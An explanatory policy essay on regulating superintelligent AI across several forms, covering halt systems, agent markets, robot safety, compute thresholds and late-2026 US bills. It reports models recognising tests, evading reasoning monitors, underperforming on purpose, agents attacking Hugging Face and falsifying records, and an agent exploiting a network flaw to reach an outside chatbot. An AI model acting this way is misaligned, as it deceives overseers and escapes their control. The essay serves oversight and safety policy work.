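Models also increasingly suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI systems, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in one of its alignment tests, which look for unwanted behaviour. This does not prove that the model acted differently, but it makes good behaviour in the test weaker evidence of how the model would act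 when it believed the situation was real.

GPT-6 Astra has the same problem. According to the newsletter Transformer, it mentioned being in a test much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. It may recognize tests even more often than that, because it writes down less of its reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, concluded that this undermined the results of Apollo's own tests. OpenAI found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, mostly when testers had told them to try. Overall, GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions in OpenAI's tests.

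If a model suspects that its alignment is being tested, this mainly makes its goals harder to determine. Developers could still measure its abilities, as long as it performs as well as it can on those tests. To stay hidden, a superintelligence would have to underperform on them too, consistently and in every kind of work.

### Why a complete surprise is unlikely

Holding back would be difficult for a model that many people use every day. Customers ask for things that no tester thought of, and they complain when a model does strangely bad work. At OpenAI, staff using GPT-6 Astra noticed the first signs of underperformance, and the monitors missed most of it. If an unusual ability appears in one task out of 100,000, a test with 1,000 tasks will probably miss it, but a service that handles a million tasks a day will produce about ten examples daily. Somebody still has to recognise them, and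 a program that suddenly works is easier to recognise than a brilliant legal argument.

Progress has also been fairly regular so far. At the pace METR measured up to early 2025, going from eight-hour software tasks to year-long ones would take more than four years, and companies would release many stronger models along the way. The pace could rise sharply once AI systems do most AI research, but the companies would know they had handed the research over to AI. Christiano's argument that a slightly worse version usually comes first applies here too, because people who have worked with the weaker system will have some idea of what the stronger one might do.

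The size of a superintelligence also makes it less likely that someone would build one by accident. If it consists of many copies of a human-level AI, it would need so many chips that no company could run it without noticing the cost. A network of agents from many firms is the exception, since each firm would see only its own bill.

If a company keeps its best model to itself for a year, customers can't help discover its unexpected behavior, so the company's staff have to find all of it themselves. The AI Futures Project notes that secrecy would be hard if a system had to learn from millions of customer conversations, but it does not expect the first human-level systems to need this.

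Gradual progress could also make people slow to react to what they see. Each new model would be only somewhat better than the last, and experts would disagree about whether it beat large groups of people at virtually everything or only at tasks that are easy to check. A superintelligence might then be in daily use for months while its users still disagreed about whether it was one.

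## What oversight each form would need

Before governments regulate a system, they need to know what it can do and who controls it, but they don't have to settle whether it is a superintelligence. Capabilities and control differ so much between the four forms that a good safeguard for one can be useless against another. For example, an emergency stop designed for a robot does nothing once somebody has read a dangerous answer from a question-answerer.

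### An oracle and the people who question it

If an oracle works as its designers hope, the main danger comes from its users. A true answer about the weak points of a power grid helps an attacker as much as the engineer who wants to fix them, so overseers have the best chance of preventing harm if they control who can ask it questions.

AI companies already do some of this. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of OpenAI's safety measures, describes how the company gives stronger abilities only to experts it has vetted, through its Daybreak programme for cyber defence and its Rosalind programme for the life sciences. OpenAI also uses AI agents and human reviewers to look for misuse afterwards, and they can combine evidence from several accounts. A filter that judged each question separately would miss someone who split a dangerous question into ten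 harmless-looking ones and asked them from ten accounts.

An overseer can also require independent checks before anyone acts on an answer. Some of these checks already exist. For example, a new drug has to go through trials whether a chemist or a machine proposed it. Checks are weakest where people can act on an answer immediately and privately, as with advice on breaking into a computer or winning an election.

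Neither measure restrains the owner, who decides which customers to trust, keeps the log and can switch off the safeguards. A partial remedy is to require two people to approve any use without safeguards, and to have an outside body hold a copy of the log. If each approver independently had a 5% chance of going along with a misuse, both would agree 0.25% of the time. An executive who appoints both approvers can easily defeat the two-person rule, so at least one of them should answer to somebody else.

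### Permissions for a population of agents

With many agents, the main danger is that the group does something nobody asked any of them to do, as in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Testing agents one at a time would miss this. An overseer can limit what each agent may do, monitor what the agents exchange, or shut down the computers they run on.

Luuk argues that limiting permissions matters more than limiting intelligence. He scores an agent's intelligence (I), relevant knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, where control means the actions open to it, and combines them like this:

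competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

An agent with the top score on all three has a competence of 3. Halving its intelligence lowers this to 2.5, while halving its control lowers it to 1.5. This follows from the formula, which has C in every term, not from any measurement. The idea is still sensible, because a brilliant agent that isn't allowed to do anything has no effect, while a stupid one with access to a power station could do a lot of damage. But agents can sometimes take permissions nobody gave them. For example, OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

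### Rules for a market of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose rules for agents from many owners that trade with each other. They want the trading to take place in a controlled environment, with monitored gates to the internet, banks and other outside systems. Suppose a shop hires an outside agent to reorganise its customer database. Under their proposals, the job would go roughly like this:

1. The agent identifies itself with a cryptographic key that nobody can forge. A central directory links the key to a legally responsible owner, who also answers for any helper agents it creates.
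2. The agent has registered for a certain role, such as running code, and can open only the tools and tables that the role requires.
3. It deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently.
4. A ledger records each action along with a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so that nobody can change an old entry without leaving a trace.
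5. An AI judge compares the result with the contract, and a program releases the payment only if the work passes.

Agents would also build reputations, and those that broke trust would lose access to the market. Automatic circuit breakers would monitor for warning signs, such as a sudden jump in transactions or one group taking most of the computing power. The breakers would first slow the agents involved and, if necessary, pause all nonessential activity.

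The size of the bond depends on how often the overseer catches cheats. If an agent can gain G by cheating and has a probability p of getting caught, a bond B makes cheating a losing bet when

p × B > (1 − p) × G

For a gain of $1,000 and a 20% chance of detection, the bond has to exceed $4,000. At a 1% chance it has to exceed $99,000, which few small firms could afford for an ordinary job.

The message board of July 2026 is a useful test case for these rules. A circuit breaker would probably have tripped, because traffic went from nothing to more than a thousand messages in three hours. Linking agents to their owners would have added little, since OpenAI owned them all. Bonds would have failed because the agents wanted to pass a test and had no interest in money. A ledger would have helped only if the agents couldn't access it, since some were trying to falsify their records.

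Tomašev and colleagues warn that safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, so careless agents may win customers unless buyers will pay extra for a safety certificate. Capable agents may also learn to stay just below any fixed alarm level, so overseers would have to vary the levels and keep them secret. Human approval becomes impractical as the number of agents grows. If a person can consider one request a minute for eight hours a day, a million agents that each make one request a day would need about 2,100 reviewers.

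The most serious problem is capture. Somebody has to run the directory and the circuit breakers, and a company or the agents themselves could take over that role and turn the safeguards off or use them against rivals. Tomašev and colleagues say the overseers must stay accountable and incorruptible, but don't explain how.

### How fast anyone could stop them

A company that runs all of its agents on its own computers can at least try to stop them together. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release, including a central halt system. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, this system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, or if the halt system itself fails. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't each have to build a way to stop their experiments.

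In thirty-five seconds, a million agents thinking at ten times human speed would do the equivalent of about eleven years of human thinking. People may need much longer than that to decide. On 20 September 2026, an agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work didn't stop for another two and a half hours. Over that whole period, a million such agents would have done about 3,200 years of thinking.

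Automatic deadlines can shorten the delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that an OpenAI run now stops if staff can't clear a warning within 30 minutes. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the runs it covers, which may tempt a company in a close race to do less of it.

A central switch also reaches only the computers connected to it. It can't stop a stolen copy, or a program that an agent has left running on somebody else's server. In a market of agents from hundreds of firms, nobody has a switch for all of them, and an overseer would have to trace every task that one agent passed to another. Tomašev and colleagues want overseers to be able to do this, and to restart the work safely after a false alarm.

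### Robots and automated laboratories

A robot can hurt somebody, and a fault in shared software can make thousands of robots do the same wrong thing. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, call reliability the core need. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes a day. To make only one a year, it would have to get 99.99997% right.

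To be 95% confident that a robot makes no more than one mistake a year, a tester would need to see about 11 million movements without a mistake, which would take one robot three years or a hundred robots eleven days. A software update could change the robot's behaviour, and the tester would then have to start again.

Most of the roughly five million industrial robots in use repeat a single task, which makes their risks fairly easy to foresee. Alexander Robey, who researches the safety of AI-run robots, told the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab that shutting down at preset limits was often enough to keep older robots safe. The robotics lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* quotes him as saying that AI-run robots need several layers of protection because they respond to many more kinds of input.

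Some of those layers should work even when the AI is wrong. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* recommends physically preventing a robot's arms from reaching into the space around a person, and fitting a physical emergency brake. These are good ideas for an arm bolted to the floor, but they are harder to apply to a humanoid, which has to keep moving to stay upright and may fall on somebody if it loses power. The limit on reach also conflicts with tasks such as carrying a patient, which require the robot to touch people.

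Software filters have a different weakness. The forum post *open questions in physical ai safety* points out that both the filter and the log depend on what the robot perceives. If the robot doesn't detect a glass door, the filter won't stop the robot from hitting it, and the log will show a clear path. A separate sensor that the AI doesn't control would help prevent such accidents and explain any that happen.

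*Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action* examined policies in the United States, Britain and the European Union and found that rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars leave important gaps. It recommends mandatory testing, certification and clearer liability. The Oxford Martin School article adds that nobody has yet tested product liability law on such cases. People can already buy the robots. Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, mentions a $4,900 home-capable model from the Chinese maker Unitree.

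Intervening is easier at an automated laboratory. A program like the one that checked GPT-5's designs at Ginkgo could also reject dangerous experiments, or hold them until a biologist reviewed them.

Rules for robots would not cover a system that hires people to do its physical work. Product law also tends to apply to one machine at a time, although a single model may control a whole fleet.

### Limits on research

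A small team's project gives an overseer very little to inspect. It might use fewer than sixteen chips, sell nothing and need no robots, so outsiders might not learn about it until it was finished. If such a project is possible, overseers could intervene only in the research itself.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research but doesn't say which research governments should ban. Eight would help governments find or deter secret projects, and twelve would apply to organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Five would check what known chips are doing, and three would keep dangerous models, methods and data from spreading.

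Many of the measures have precedents. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and a government could similarly station inspectors in AI companies. It could also have an AI system read a company's code and report only signs of banned work. These methods would not work against a team of ten people who never declared their project.

Scher trusts whistleblowers and intelligence agencies most to find secret projects. The US securities regulator pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A similar reward could help expose even a small team. If it raised each member's chance of talking from 1% to 10%, the chance that at least one of ten would talk would rise from about 10% to 65%. Rewards would help less once AI systems did the research, because the team would need fewer people.

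A ban would also discourage people from trying. Scher guesses that it would cut total effort on frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its former level, but calls the figure speculative. Whether that would be enough depends on how much work remains. Byrnes thinks his brain-like method would need little work once it looked promising. If he is right, one determined team could finish it even if everyone else had stopped. A ban could delay the earlier search for the method far more, since that may need many people over decades. But during that search, nobody can tell which obscure line of research the ban should cover.

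Lie detector tests could expose many innocent people to suspicion and searches, even if they were only a first step towards further investigation. Scher includes them among the 28 measures but notes that scientists haven't shown them to be reliable, and estimates that tens of thousands of researchers have the relevant skills. Suppose inspectors test 20,000 researchers, 20 of whom are breaking the rules, with a detector that is right 90% of the time. It would catch 18 of the guilty and accuse 1,998 innocent people.

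Open science would suffer as well. One of the measures is to review sensitive results before publication, much as American law treats nuclear weapon designs as secret from the start. Bomb designs have few other uses, but a better learning method might also help doctors read scans. Withholding results would also make it harder for researchers to find mistakes in each other's work. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of the measures for surveillance, political repression and the suppression of legitimate research.

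| Form | Main danger | Where an overseer could intervene | What would miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A customer or the owner uses true answers to do harm | Who may ask, which answers need checking, who holds the log | Limits on tools, or a halt after somebody has read the answer |
| Population of agents | The group does something nobody asked of any member | Permissions, exchanges between agents, the computers they run on | Tests of one agent at a time |
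| Robot or automated laboratory | Injury or damage, possibly by many machines at once | Testing before sale, stops that don't depend on the AI, checks before each experiment | Rules that cover only software, or a stop on one machine when the fault is in shared software |
| Small team's project | Nobody outside knows about it until it is finished | Research, publication and insiders who might talk | Compute thresholds, satellite searches and licences for released products |

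### Laws that count compute

Existing laws on advanced AI mostly fit large companies that train large models. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must evaluate it, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the rest have lighter duties.

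GPT-6 Astra, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is far above both thresholds. The middle estimate for training a brain-like system, 10²⁴ FLOP, is below both, and Byrnes's two-week run of 5 × 10²¹ FLOP would use one 2,000th of the EU threshold. At $3 per chip per hour, that run would cost only about $10,000, so a threshold low enough to include it would also include a great many university projects.

The thresholds also don't account for how many copies of a model are running. A company that goes from a thousand instances to a million has done no more training, so it crosses no new threshold. In a patchwork of specialists, every model could be below the threshold even if the network as a whole were extremely capable. The European Commission can classify a smaller model as a systemic risk, but only if it knows about the model.

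Compute thresholds treat an oracle and an agent alike if their training runs were the same size. This is reasonable, because a few lines of code can turn one into the other. But it means developers need other rules about who may use an oracle and what an agent may access.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators can see what a compute figure can't show, such as what a company does with its newest model before release. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions.

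OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

These arrangements suit a population of agents inside one company well, and also an oracle that its owner might misuse. Someone with an employee's access may notice a secret project or an odd pattern in the agents' messages. But the evaluators had access only because the companies chose to give it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026), an advocacy group, and its allies told the US Senate in September that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow. They want audits to be mandatory and independent. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly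 Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, likewise calls for a law placing independent monitors in all AI companies, not just those that volunteer.

Even mandatory evaluators would see only the companies they worked in. They would miss a hidden team, and might also miss harm caused by interactions between different companies' agents.

### The American proposals of late 2026

By 4 December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) explain in *The strongest AI bills yet* that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

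Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which scaled a developer's duties to its size. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

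Approval before release works well for a product, but an owner who kept an oracle for private use would never have to apply, and neither would a small team that did not intend to sell anything.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. The government could limit how fast abilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, as in the attack on Hugging Face. Liability is harder to assign when agents from twenty companies cause the harm together. For such cases, Tomašev and colleagues suggest borrowing from company law, which holds a firm responsible as a single body.

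Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to come into force, though emergency powers to halt a model would apply almost immediately. If the length of the software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold over those 18 months.

Another bill addresses the need to stop a large population of agents. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announces the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow them down, suspend them or shut them off. This makes sense for agents in a company's data centres, but a developer has no such switch for a model that somebody has downloaded and runs at home.

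All of these proposals leave a gap during training, when a system might become dangerous before anyone uses it, even inside the company. Byrnes expects this of a brain-like AI. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a rule would close some of the gap for large companies, but a hidden team wouldn't file the documents.

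The proposals also leave the physical safety of robots mostly to other laws. Evaluators might test the model that controls a robot, but someone else would have to test hardware such as the robot's brakes.

### Whether to guard against the unlikely form

Lawmakers could write rules only for the form they think most likely, or also guard against an unlikely form that would defeat those rules. The sponsors of the original FRONTIER Act took the narrower approach. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor, said the act focused only on the handful of companies that develop the most advanced models. Scher and his colleagues at MIRI want a treaty that restricts both chips and research, because better methods could otherwise make up for a shortage of chips.

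The case for the narrower approach is that regulators have limited time and public support. Greenblatt gives a true basement project a chance of about 3%. If that is roughly right, a rule that made large companies' projects half as dangerous would do far more good than one that stopped every basement project. Inspecting a few companies also intrudes on far fewer people than watching tens of thousands of researchers. And if Byrnes is right that effective regulation of research is hopeless, watching those researchers would achieve very little.

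Supporters of the broader rules can answer that 3% is a high chance of losing control of the most powerful technology ever made. Regulating only large projects might also raise that figure by pushing people towards small ones that governments couldn't detect. If governments stopped large training runs, researchers who still wanted to build a superintelligence would have much more reason to look for a cheap method, including some who had until then been paid to work on other methods.

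That answer is strong if governments intend to stop large projects altogether, but much weaker if they only want to make them safer. A company that has to admit inspectors and install a halt system still has good reasons to keep its data centres and staff. It therefore seems sensible to begin oversight with the large companies and to restrict research only as part of a general halt, when small teams would account for much more of the remaining danger.

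Some protections against small teams could begin now. Governments could open safe channels for whistleblowers, which Scher considers among the least intrusive of the 28 measures. Operators of power grids and water systems could require several people to approve any dangerous step, which would help against a hostile AI regardless of who built it. Methods for checking what chips are doing still need years of development, so a government that might want them would have to start funding the work well before it decided to use them.
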